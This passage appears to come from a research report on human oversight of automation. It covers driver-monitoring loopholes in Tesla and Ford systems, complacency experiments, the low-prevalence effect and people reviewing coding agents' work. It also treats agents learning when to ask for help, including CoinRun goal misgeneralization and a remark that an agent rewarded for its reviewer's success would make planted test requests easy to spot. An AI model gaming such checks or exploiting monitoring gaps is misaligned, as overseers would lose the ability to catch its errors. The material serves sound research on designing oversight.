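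For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. It was visible for at least 5 seconds in 59 and at least 10 seconds in 19. In 82% of the 135 incidents with data on drivers' responses, the driver either didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact, even though the drivers had met Tesla's criteria for being engaged.

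These crashes show that a driver could satisfy the check and still miss something that was in plain view for several seconds. We can't tell from them how often drivers pass the check while inattentive, or whether Autopilot raises the risk of crashing. NHTSA noted that Tesla doesn't learn of every crash, since it mostly receives data on those in which airbags or similar devices deploy.

Investigators also compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' systems and called Tesla an outlier because it combined a weak check on the driver with few limits on where the system would operate. A token nudge of the wheel kept Autopilot running, but when drivers tried to adjust the steering themselves, it resisted and then switched its automatic steering off. The other systems that NHTSA tested paused their steering while the driver adjusted it and resumed afterwards.

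Tesla filed a recall on December 12, 2023, covering about 2 million cars. Transport Topics' *NHTSA Investigates Whether Tesla Autopilot Recall Did Enough* describes the remedy, a software update that increased warnings to drivers. Under the recall notice, which Teslarati quotes, drivers who repeatedly failed to stay engaged could also lose access to automatic steering. The threat of suspension gives drivers a reason to care about more than the current warning, but the car can only suspend access for failures it detects.

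Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes after the update and concerns from the agency's preliminary tests. It also says that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part. The crash count is hard to interpret without the number of miles driven. The opt-in is more worrying, since the drivers who most need a stricter check are probably the least likely to choose one.

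NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, or almost 99%, as having received the remedy. This figure counts cars with the new software and does not measure whether their drivers are more attentive. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion to its inquiry.

### A month with Autopilot

Mueller and colleagues, from the non-profit Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied how drivers adapt to the torque check. Their 14 participants, 12 of them men, had never used partial automation. Each used a 2020 Model 3 as a personal car for a month, after half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour of training on the road. Cameras recorded the driver and the road, and annotators coded the footage frame by frame from 10 seconds before each reminder to 10 seconds after it.

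The participants drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 reminders. They ended 98% of these at the first stage. The other 72 escalated, and 16 of those continued all the way to a lockout. One driver had 12 of the lockouts, and three others had the remaining four. The researchers estimated the rates for each week, adjusting for differences between drivers:

| Week | Reminders that ended at stage 1, per 1,000 miles | Escalated reminders, per 1,000 miles | Number of lockouts |
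| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

From the first week to the fourth, the rate of first-stage reminders rose by 26% and the rate of escalations fell by 64%. The escalation estimate is less certain because it is based on 38 events in the first week and 9 in the fourth.

One explanation for the fall is that the drivers became more attentive. An escalation usually meant that a driver had failed to answer the first warning for about 15 seconds. Long lapses carry a higher risk of a crash, so having fewer of them is a benefit. The lockouts may have helped, since three of the four drivers who experienced one evidently wanted Autopilot back and tried to switch it on again, two of them 2 seconds later.

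Alternatively, drivers may have learned how long they could neglect the wheel before facing any consequences. They would then trigger more first-stage reminders, respond to them and go back to what they were doing. The footage fits this explanation much better. Around first-stage reminders, the share of time that drivers had no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in the fourth week than in the first. The share of time they spent looking away from both the road and the car's display rose by 9 points, as did the share they spent on things like eating or using a phone. They also took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner after a reminder ended.

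Drivers mostly stopped ignoring the first warning and began using it as a cue to touch the wheel. They had about 15 seconds before the first stage escalated and usually ended it in about 3. They did not get noticeably quicker at reaching for the wheel. Drivers whose hands were off it took an estimated 2.77 seconds to touch it in the first week and 2.81 in the fourth.

The share of reminders that escalated fell from 4.6% in the first week to 0.8% in the fourth, while the drivers spent more time with their hands off the wheel and their eyes off the road. If Tesla had judged the check by that share, it would have seen an improvement.

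First-stage reminders also drew drivers' eyes from the road. The share of time drivers looked at the road fell from 77% to 56% while a reminder was showing, because many of them looked at the central display where it appeared. In about half of the cases where the footage showed the driver's hands, at least one was already on the wheel, as Tesla asked, when the reminder started.

The study's annotators didn't code whole trips, so the drivers' behaviour between reminders could have changed differently. Darkness, sunglasses and other problems hid the drivers' eyes in about a third of the first-stage episodes. The participants were also new to the car, so some of the change may have come from getting comfortable with it. However, the rise in first-stage reminders was measured across all the miles driven on Autopilot. A driver can trigger a reminder while watching the road with both hands off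 the wheel, but glances away from the road also increased, so that is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), Mueller said that the reminders are very effective at changing behaviour, but that turning this into more attentive driving requires better safeguards. The same release describes a companion study of 29 people driving a Volvo whose system also required hands on the wheel. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with the system on than when driving unassisted. Even the group whose cars had improved reminders was distracted more than 30% of the time while using the system.

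### Cameras that watch the eyes

A camera pointed at the driver's face measures attention more closely than a steering-wheel torque sensor does. It can detect a driver who holds the wheel while reading a phone in their lap, and the system doesn't need to interrupt a driver who watches the road with both hands off the wheel. But the manufacturer still has to decide which eye movements count as attention.

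NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines how Ford made that decision for BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's head and eyes. If the driver looks away from the road for more than 5 seconds without a break, the car gives a warning, which becomes more urgent until the car brakes. Any look towards the road lasting at least 0.2 seconds restarts the timer. A driver could therefore look away for 5 seconds, glance up for 0.2 and repeat this indefinitely. That driver would spend

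$$\frac{5}{5 + 0.2} \approx 96\%$$

of the time looking elsewhere without ever getting a warning.

On February 24, 2024, a Ford using BlueCruise hit a stationary car in San Antonio, Texas, at 74.7 mph, killing the other driver. In the 5 seconds before the crash, the Ford's driver looked forward three times, for a total of at most 0.4 seconds. He spent most of that time looking at the central screen, probably for directions to a charging station. The monitoring system rated him attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, and gave no warning.

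A week later, another Ford using BlueCruise hit two stopped cars in Philadelphia and killed both their drivers. The Ford's driver was impaired by alcohol and doing about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, and the NTSB thought she had probably been using her phone. Ford's system couldn't distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held up in the same line of sight, so she could have held hers there without getting a warning. Ford also hadn't designed the system to detect drowsiness or impairment.

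The NTSB recommended that Ford change its system to add up short distractions over a longer period and to distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road. Adding up glances would close the loophole in the timer. It isn't clear that this change would have prevented the San Antonio crash, because the car recorded only the last 5 seconds of the driver's gaze, and a warning might have had to come before then.

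Neither change would catch a driver who looks at the road while thinking about something else. Mueller and colleagues point out that no technology on the market can determine what a driver is thinking, so a car can only infer engagement from behaviour.

### Driver monitoring in 2026

Tesla has also moved to cameras. Since 2024, a camera above the mirror has been the main monitor for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), its more capable system, which still requires the driver's constant attention. According to the owner's manual, as reported in *Tesla driver caught asleep at 100 km/h* (Lambert, 2026), this monitoring won't activate in poor light, when something covers the camera, or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. In July 2026, a family in British Columbia filmed a Tesla driver in large sunglasses, apparently asleep at about 100 km/h with two sleeping children in the car. Lambert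 blames the sunglasses, which is plausible, but the video alone can't show what the car detected.

*Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) lists ways some owners deliberately hide their eyes, including sunglasses, doll heads and photographs of the owner placed in front of the lens. NBC News had found 43 videos of Tesla drivers who appeared to be asleep or distracted, 17 of them posted in 2026, though the videos don't show how common this is. One owner who sleeps while the system drives told NBC News that "as it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away", which is a clear description of automation complacency.

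Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that in September, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the US government whether it had tested Tesla's safeguards with the camera obstructed or the driver wearing sunglasses or a hat. He also objected to a message encouraging drivers to "stay focused with FSD" after the car has detected that they are drowsy. This seems a poor response to drowsiness, because it promotes further use of the system.

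The United States had no federal performance standard for driver monitoring when the NTSB published its BlueCruise findings in March 2026. The board asked NHTSA to require all new cars with partial automation to have monitoring that minimises disengagement, complacency and misuse. It noted that the IIHS and Euro NCAP, a European organisation that rates car safety, already used stricter tests.

In Europe, the Dutch vehicle regulator approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in April 2026 under a United Nations regulation, after 18 months of assessment and 1.6 million kilometres of driving. Drivers there must complete a tutorial and pass a quiz before they can switch it on. The quiz checks that they know the rules, but not whether they still follow them an hour into a journey. Five other EU countries accepted the Dutch certificate without running their own tests. The assessment has been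 confidential since 2024 at Tesla's request, so outside researchers can't examine how the regulator tested the monitoring.

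## Experiments on people who monitor automation

Since the early 1990s, psychologists have given people an automated system to watch, made it fail at chosen moments, and counted how many failures the people noticed. This measures the catch rate directly, whereas the simulator study of train engineers measured only how fast they answered an alarm. It also shows how often people overlook faults that do no harm, which accident investigators rarely learn.

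### Complacency in a simulated cockpit

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment, in which Raja Parasuraman's laboratory at the Catholic University of America tested 40 people on a simple flight simulator. An earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes the procedure in detail and gives results for 24 people.

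Each participant did three jobs at once on one screen. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window, pumped fuel between tanks to keep two of them at a set level, and watched four temperature and pressure gauges. When a gauge's pointer strayed from its normal position, a computer usually detected it, turned on a red light and corrected the fault within 4 seconds. When the computer missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had 10 seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

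Sixteen faults occurred every 10 minutes. In one group, the computer consistently caught 14 of the 16 for some participants and 9 for others. In the other group, the number it caught alternated between 14 and 9 every 10 minutes. The researchers warned all participants that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed. They also told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel.

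Both groups had been good at spotting faults during manual practice, and their catch rates didn't differ to a statistically significant degree in the first 10 minutes with the computer. After that, the group with alternating reliability did significantly better in every 10-minute block. Its catch rate passed 80% after 40 minutes, while the constant-reliability group's stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers simulated a breakdown by switching off the computer's monitoring. The constant-reliability group improved but still caught fewer faults than the other group.

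Within the constant group, participants whose computer missed 7 faults in every 10 minutes did no better at monitoring it than those whose computer missed 2. The researchers explained this with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it and stop revising that view if the device keeps behaving the same way. On this account, the computer's consistency made people complacent. The subgroups were small, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of reliability, and it didn't test a computer that was right 99% of the time.

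In the 1993 paper, however, participants caught failures very efficiently when they had nothing to do except watch the gauges, whether or not the reliability varied. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, likewise concludes that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't overcome it.

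People who use AI agents are usually in the situation that produces complacency. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that users have to pursue their own goal while also granting permissions, judging the agent's accuracy and anticipating what its actions might lead to. Many people start an agent so that they can work on something else.

### Handing the job back for ten minutes

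Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested a way to keep people alert without making the automation less reliable. Participants used a similar simulator for three 30-minute sessions while a computer monitored the engine gauges. In the middle of the second session, the researchers turned the automation off for one group for 10 minutes, so these participants had to find every fault themselves. In another group, they did this only for people whose monitoring up to then had fallen below a set standard. The remaining participants had automation throughout.

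All the groups caught few failures in the first 40 minutes. After the 10 minutes of manual work, both treated groups caught significantly more, even though the computer was again doing most of the monitoring. The experiment ended about 40 minutes later, so it can't show how long the improvement would have lasted or how often someone would need to repeat the manual work.

This was very different from pressing a reset button or nudging a steering wheel, because for 10 minutes participants could do the job only by looking at the gauges and deciding whether something was wrong. It also took much more of their time, and a check-in that works this way would likewise take more of a supervisor's time. Someone supervising a coding agent would have to write some of the code, or at least work out what a command should be before seeing the agent's version.

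The spell of manual work doesn't seem to have hidden drawbacks. In another experiment in the 1992 report, people who took a task back after 10 minutes of automation performed about as well as they had before it. Engineers call the general approach adaptive automation. In *Teaming with Technology*, Johnson combined studies of it published between 2000 and 2025 and found that it reliably reduced people's workload and moderately improved their performance and safety. However, those studies cover many ways of dividing work between people and machines, so they only indirectly support a spell of manual work.

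Returning the job only to people who are doing badly leaves attentive people alone, but it requires knowing who is doing badly. The experimenters knew because they had created the failures. An employer whose staff approve an agent's requests would normally learn of a missed danger only after it had done damage.

### Learning from failures in training

A simpler idea is to let people see the automation fail before they start relying on it. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) tested this with 24 engineering students, later excluding one for not following the instructions. The students looked after a spacecraft's simulated life-support system while doing two small unrelated tasks. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the aid by clicking on tank levels, gas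 flows and other readings.

The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. Half received only this warning, and the aid worked perfectly throughout their training. For the others, the aid failed to raise an alarm for 2 of the 10 training faults, and the researchers gave them feedback on which faults they had detected. Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, and 14 faults occurred. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

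| | Only warned | Warned and saw missed alarms in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings checked per minute before the first nine faults | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |

Seeing missed alarms in training was far more effective than a warning, and the effect lasted. Students who had seen them were still checking after nine correct alarms in a row. The other students had almost caught up by the second missed alarm, presumably because they had learned from the first, which could have been fatal in a spacecraft.

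The benefit applied only to the kind of failure the students had seen. Both groups checked about 60% of the readings relevant to the aid's diagnoses, and 74% of all the students carried out the wrong repair for the last fault. Bahner and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment in which the same laboratory exposed trainees to wrong diagnoses instead. Those trainees checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch more closely while the aid showed no alarm. Someone who has caught an agent inventing a reference may therefore become more careful about checking its references but no more careful about checking which files it deletes.

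The students who avoided the wrong repair had checked 89% of the relevant readings on the earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who made the mistake. But a fifth of those who made it had looked at every reading they needed to prove the diagnosis wrong. They had either not understood the readings or trusted the aid over them. Under a reward based on which pages a reviewer opens, these students would have ranked among the most careful.

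### Why people miss rare things

The automation in these experiments failed often, at least twice in every 10 minutes in the cockpit study. A good AI agent might make only one dangerous request in a thousand, and people are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it is rarely there. Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this "prevalence effect" in 2005. According to the usual explanation, which Cox (2026) summarises in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, people demand stronger evidence before reporting a target when targets are rare, and they give up sooner when they haven't found one.

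People also raise fewer false alarms when the problems they are looking for are rare. In a review queue, the reviewer would work faster and reject fewer harmless requests, which would look like an improvement, but they would also miss more of the dangerous ones.

In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs measured performance across millions of trials of a game in which players search luggage for illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the 78 illegal items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted these items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

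Those figures can illustrate what happens when an agent becomes safer. Suppose a reviewer sees 100,000 requests from an agent and 2% are dangerous. If the reviewer catches 92% of those, the number that get through is

$$100{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 0.08 = 160$$

The developer then improves the agent until only 0.1% of its requests are dangerous. If the reviewer's catch rate falls to 27%, the number that get through is

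$$100{,}000 \times 0.001 \times 0.73 = 73$$

The agent has become 20 times safer, but the number of dangerous actions that reach the world has only roughly halved. With the original catch rate, only 8 would have got through. The drop in the catch rate would be hard to see in the approval rate, which would be above 99.9% at either catch rate if the reviewer approves every safe request.

Reading a command is different from scanning a picture, so the drop for reviewers could be smaller or larger than it was in the game. It may be larger because the players' performance depended on how often each particular item appeared. A reviewer might therefore do well on a familiar danger and badly on an unusual one, even if dangerous requests as a whole were fairly common. In mammography, about 0.5% of scans show cancer, but one specific sign of it appears in fewer than 0.05%.

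In some laboratory searches, people sometimes answered too quickly and reported no target even though they had seen it, and they corrected themselves when the experimenters let them take back their last response. A short delay before an approved action runs, with a button to cancel it, might therefore let people correct some mistakes, though it wouldn't help someone who never saw the danger.

Looking less hard for rare problems can also be sensible. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates when it is worth the time to check every line of an AI-drafted financial summary. A full check takes 27 minutes and an undetected error wastes 10 hours (600 minutes), so checking everything saves time only if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts contain an error. The paper tested this reasoning on AI reviewers, not people. The reviewers checked more as the stated error rate rose, but they didn't follow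 the predicted pattern.

The same arithmetic applies to permission requests. If reading a request properly takes a minute, one request in 1,000 is dangerous and the reader always recognises it, then reading every request is worthwhile if a dangerous one would do more harm than losing 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours) of the reader's time. An agent that can only spoil a draft probably doesn't need that much attention, but one that can delete a company's database does. But people seem to adjust their attention mostly to how often they find something, and much less to how much harm a miss would do.

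### Planted weapons at airports

Airports respond to the prevalence effect by adding artificial targets. Their system, called threat image projection, occasionally inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a passenger's bag. When screeners notice the weapon and press a button, they learn that it was artificial, then check the bag again in case it also contains something real. If they miss it, they get a message saying so.

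This makes targets more common. If one bag in 1,000 contains a real threat and the software adds 20 artificial ones, the share of images with a target rises from 0.1% to about 2%. Since the artificial threats look like real ones until the screener responds, the screener has to search for both in the same way. The messages also show screeners what they personally overlook, much as the failures in training did for the engineering students.

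The other benefit is that the airport can calculate each screener's catch rate, because it knows where every artificial threat was. This would be impossible with real bombs. The calculation requires many artificial threats, however, and a manager who judges screeners on a few dozen images will often reward luck. If a screener catches 16 out of 20, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere between 58% and 92%. With 160 out of 200, the range narrows to between 74% and 85%.

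The system's effect on the detection of real weapons is harder to establish, because real bombs are very rare and nobody can count the weapons that get through. The experiments give good reason to expect some benefit, since people find common targets more easily and check more closely after experiencing a failure. They also suggest that the benefit could be narrow. A library of pistol images would probably do little to help a screener recognise an unfamiliar explosive.

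Screeners can also learn to recognise the planted images. A screener who has seen the same pistol from the same angle ten times may be remembering the picture instead of searching the bag, and inserting an image can leave visual traces that a real object would not. The catch rate would then rise for planted images but stay the same for real threats. Airports can slow this down by renewing and varying the images, but tying pay or dismissal to the score gives screeners a stronger reason to learn them.

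Researchers have had to account for tests changing people's behaviour. In one experiment in the 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues, the automation did a whole task by itself, and the researchers had it make occasional small errors. Participants later reported noticing 50% of these in the joystick task, 40% in the gauge task and 25% in the fuel task. The researchers didn't ask about the errors after every block, because participants would have started hunting for them. The experiment was meant to measure ordinary attention, whereas airports want screeners to hunt all the time.

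People who review an agent's requests could also be tested with planted ones. The software would have to intercept these so that approving one had no effect. Someone other than the agent should write them, because an agent rewarded for its reviewer's success would make them easy to spot.

### People supervising coding agents

Researchers have repeated parts of this work with AI agents. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent wrote correct code. In two it made an error that caused an automatic check to fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two it made a "silent" error that passed the check, so participants could find it only by reading the code, thinking about the requirements or writing further tests. The researchers had told participants the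 check covered only basic functions.

The passing check had much the same effect as the green light in the cockpit. Participants found and fixed only 28 of the 71 silent errors for which the researchers had a result. In 79% of the tasks where they missed a silent error, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Skilled programmers did better than beginners, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Catch rates ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the overall figure is a poor guide to how often people miss errors in real work.

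The study also tested whether a visible failure makes people more careful afterwards. Overall it didn't, since participants caught roughly two in five silent errors both before and after a visible failure. The order of the tasks seemed to matter, though. Participants caught 12 of the 24 silent errors that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

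After one correct task, the catch rate fell to 9%, below the rate of about two in five expected if people had only lost the extra care they took after a failure. The 11 tasks came from only six people, so chance may account for much of the drop. The correct task may also have reassured people that the agent was now working properly.

Even so, the programmers differed strikingly from the engineering students, whose extra care lasted through nine correct alarms. What each group learned from failure may explain the difference. The students discovered that the aid could fail without raising an alarm. The programmers saw the automatic check catch and explain an error, which could easily have taught them to trust it.

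Another result from the experiment fits this explanation. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had performed, including on requirements that the automatic check didn't cover. Participants then caught 51% of silent errors, up from 28%, while their confidence barely changed. Some of the improvement could have come from practice, since there was no comparison group that didn't see the results.

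The researchers recorded nearly everything that might reveal attention, but most of it was uninformative. Heart rate and breathing did not differ between caught and missed errors, and eye movements, typing speed and cursor movement gave no reliable signal. The clearest differences were that participants took almost twice as long over tasks in which they caught the error (10.8 minutes against 5.8) and spent more of that time not typing (62% against 43%), presumably because they were reading or thinking. A device that treated inactivity as inattention, as a locomotive alerter does, would have interrupted the best reviewers most.

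Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat useful. Of the 16 participants who caught one silent error and missed the other, 10 said they had been more thorough in the task where they caught the error, and only one said the opposite. But someone who gave a higher rating than another person hadn't necessarily checked more, so an employer could not use the ratings to compare reviewers. If it tried, reviewers would have a strong incentive to inflate them.

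A laboratory session lasts an hour or two, so it can't show how a reviewer changes over several months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked at 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects in 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. The average number of comments they left on specific lines of code fell by 22% over the course of their reviewing.

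Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but acknowledge that the agents' code may have improved. Reviewers approved a falling share of human-written code in the same projects, which suggests that they weren't becoming more lenient in general. Better code from the agents could also produce that pattern, and would reduce the number of comments because there would be less to criticise. The best evidence against this explanation is that approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done and hardly at all with the date, whereas improving code should have made it rise with the date. However, most reviewers gained experience as the months passed, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Settling the question would require measuring how many bad changes the reviewers let through, which the study did not do.

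The paper suggests rotating reviewers and checking the work of anyone who approves many changes in a row. Such a run is suspicious in this setting because reviewers approve fewer than half of the submissions they see. It would be much less suspicious for permission requests, which are nearly all safe, so even a perfect reviewer would rarely refuse one.

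## Robots and game-playing agents that learn when to call for help

Reviewers who see mostly harmless requests tend to miss the dangerous ones, which is a good reason to make an agent ask less often. Researchers who train robots to call for help usually do this by penalizing the robot for each request. A bonus for asking is a negative penalty, so their experiments also give some idea of what a bonus would do.

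The usual design adds a request for help to the agent's existing actions, such as moving or picking things up. When the agent asks, a helper supplies a fact, chooses the next move or takes control for a while. *A Framework for Learning to Request Rich and Contextually Useful Information*, by Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé III, describes an agent with degraded perception that searches simulated buildings. It succeeded two to seven times as often as agents that couldn't ask, and about a quarter of its actions were requests to a simulated human.

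### How the cost of asking sets the threshold

Muraleedharan and Anamika (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, write out the objective for a robot arm that can query a helper. It consists of the task reward plus the helper's feedback, minus a charge for each query, with a cap on the total number of queries. Without the feedback and the cap, the agent learns to maximise

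$$J = \mathbb{E}[\text{task reward}] - c \times \mathbb{E}[\text{number of requests}]$$

where $c$ is the cost of one request.

This cost determines how confident the agent must be before it acts alone. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1, and the agent has a probability $p$ of being right by itself. Answering alone then earns $p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$ on average. If the helper is always right, asking earns $1 - c$. Asking is better when

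$$p < 1 - \frac{c}{2}$$

With a penalty of 0.2 for asking, the agent asks whenever its confidence is below 90%. With a penalty of 1, it asks below 50%, and with a penalty of 2, it never asks.

If asking earns a bonus of 0.2 instead of a penalty, the threshold is 110%, so the agent asks even when it is certain. In the earlier calculation based on PACT, a bonus of this size only made the robot somewhat more cautious, because it lost the point for going ahead unaided when it asked a needless question. Here the agent can ask, answer correctly and collect both rewards, so any bonus makes it ask every time.

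Li, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Learning through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions*, used this scoring to train a program that answers questions about films, with a penalty for asking of between 0 and 2. A simulated teacher answered the program's questions. Versions of the program that lacked the necessary facts always asked when the penalty was low. As the penalty rose, they asked less and their accuracy fell. In a task where the teacher revealed the answer when asked, a version that had all the relevant facts also asked for help it didn't need, because the penalty was low.

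A penalty for asking for help has little effect if it is too small to compete with the task reward. Muraleedharan and Anamika trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a cube. It succeeded 61% of the time when it trained without help and 100% when it asked for help at every step. Their method, which asks only when progress stalls, also reached 100%, with about half as many requests. But the penalty was only 0.05 per request and the total reward was close to 200, so asking at every step still scored highest after penalties, at 198.4 compared with 192.4 for their method. Asking at random matched their method's success rate with about the same number of requests, which they attribute to the simplicity of the task.

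### When asking is free or nearly free

Few researchers report how an agent behaves without a penalty for asking, perhaps because the answer seems obvious. In *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Singi, He and colleagues (2023) trained agents to cross a grid with traps, where a simulated expert always supplied the best move. They penalized one agent for each call, reasoning that an agent with a perfect expert would otherwise learn to call every time. They do not present this as an experimental result.

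The availability of help also changed where that agent went. On one map it headed for places where it could call the expert, while an agent trained without the expert went around them. This was efficient and earned the first agent more reward, but it suggests that an agent that has learned to count on a reliable helper may enter risky situations it would otherwise avoid.

*Good Time to Ask* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence on requests that carry almost no penalty. Its agent searched simulated kitchens for objects such as an apple or a bowl. It earned 10 points for finding the object and lost 0.01 at every step. Asking for help took one step and carried no extra penalty, and a simulated teacher then marked the object's exact position if it was in view. Between 25% and 42% of the agent's actions were requests, depending on whether the kitchens and objects were new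 to it. By the researchers' measure, 58% to 71% of those requests came when the agent should already have had a good idea where the object was. This probably overstates the share of unnecessary requests, because the measure assumes that the agent remembers everything it has seen.

The agent also became dependent on the teacher. In familiar kitchens with familiar objects, it succeeded 71% of the time with the teacher present and 5% of the time without. An agent that had never been able to ask for help succeeded 35% of the time. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by making the teacher absent from some training episodes. An agent trained with the teacher present in 75% of episodes succeeded 72% of the time with help and 34% without, and requests fell from 35% to 23% of actions. But when both the kitchen and the object were new, this agent benefited much less from the teacher's help, succeeding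 9% of the time compared with 26% for the agent whose teacher was always present in training.

An agent that never discovers the value of asking questions won't ask them, however small the penalty for asking. In *Asking for Knowledge* (2022), a simple agent that could query a source of information learned to ask nothing. The paper suggests that the extra actions made useful experiences rarer during training, and that the agent had no good way to benefit from the answers. A bonus for asking could help such an agent discover that value, though it would then need some other reason to stop asking.

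### The CoinRun agent and its mentor

An agent also has to recognise when it needs help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studies this in CoinRun, a video game where a character runs and jumps to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. The agent learned to run right, and when the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent jumped over it and kept going. This is called goal misgeneralization, because the agent has learned a goal that matches the intended one only in training.

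The agent earned 10 for reaching the coin and nothing otherwise. The researchers subtracted nothing from the reward for asking, because the burden of a request varies so much between applications, and instead compared methods at the same frequency of requests. A separate rule called for help whenever some measure of uncertainty passed a threshold; the agent itself was not trained to ask. The mentor was another agent, trained on levels with the coin in varying places, and it supplied the next move on request.

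Across 1,000 levels, the agent did better with every method of asking for help than it did playing alone. But with the rules based on uncertainty about the next move, it mostly asked after reaching the right-hand wall and finding no coin. It rarely asked when it passed the coin, even though the coin's position was the only thing that had changed. Asking at random times worked significantly better than these rules, and about as well as the best rule based on detecting unusual scenes. The researchers suspect that random requests did well because many came early, before the agent had gone wrong.

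To find out how much better an agent could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two more policies on the test levels themselves. At every step, each policy chose between the agent's move and the mentor's. The policy that received the screen image asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the agent's internal representation of the scene, and it asked more often without the coin (13.4%) than with it (6.1%), mostly near ledges. That representation apparently didn't include the coin, since the coin's position had never mattered in training. Both policies did better than the mentor playing alone, so handing over every move would not have been the best strategy even if asking carried no penalty.

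This is a serious problem for any scheme that relies on the agent to decide when to check in. Changing the penalty for asking a question doesn't help an agent that can't tell anything is wrong. Check-ins at random times don't depend on the agent noticing a problem, but they take up a person's time even when nothing is wrong.

Some of the same researchers later restored the penalty for using an expert. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) subtracted a fraction of the average reward per step when an agent used the expert, and tested each method at several fractions. At the highest fraction, an agent that left the whole task to the expert would earn roughly zero. They compared 23 methods in 19 simulated environments. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of a policy trained with access to the test conditions.

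### Ask-to-Act

Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help with Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to paying for questions. In their Ask-to-Act task, a simulated household robot gets an instruction like "Bring the cup" in a home with several cups. It has to explore, work out which cup the user means by asking yes-or-no questions about its appearance, size or location, and deliver it. Its reward at each step was

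$$r = 10\,S + 2.5\,G + U - 0.05\,E - 0.01$$

where $S$ is 1 if the robot completes the task, $G$ is 1 if it reaches a subgoal, and $E$ is 1 if it asks a question beyond its budget, which was normally the minimum number needed. $U$ is the reward for a useful question. If the task needed three questions, each useful one earned a third of a point, and any after that earned nothing.

A language model, Llama 3, played the human. The researchers gave it a text description of the whole scene and told it which object the user wanted. It generated the answers and also listed the subgoals and the sequences of questions that would identify the object. Those lists determined what earned a reward.

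The results for homes that the robot hadn't seen in training were:

| Agent | Success | Questions asked ÷ minimum needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full reward | 89.8% | 2.6 |
| Rewards for success and subgoals, none for questions | 34.9% | 3.8 |
| Reward for success only | 0% | 0 |
| Full method, but unable to ask | 33.7% | 0 |
| Random choice of object, with perfect delivery | 37.3% | – |
| Imitation of about 40,000 successful examples | 48.2% | 1.5 |
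| GPT-4o, with a text record of what it had seen | 61.8% | 3.2 |

GPT-4o, a 2024 model, did better (96.2%) than the trained robot when it had a complete text description of the home and some worked examples, while the robot had to rely on its camera. The robot's success rate fell to 65.2% on tasks that required more questions than those in training.

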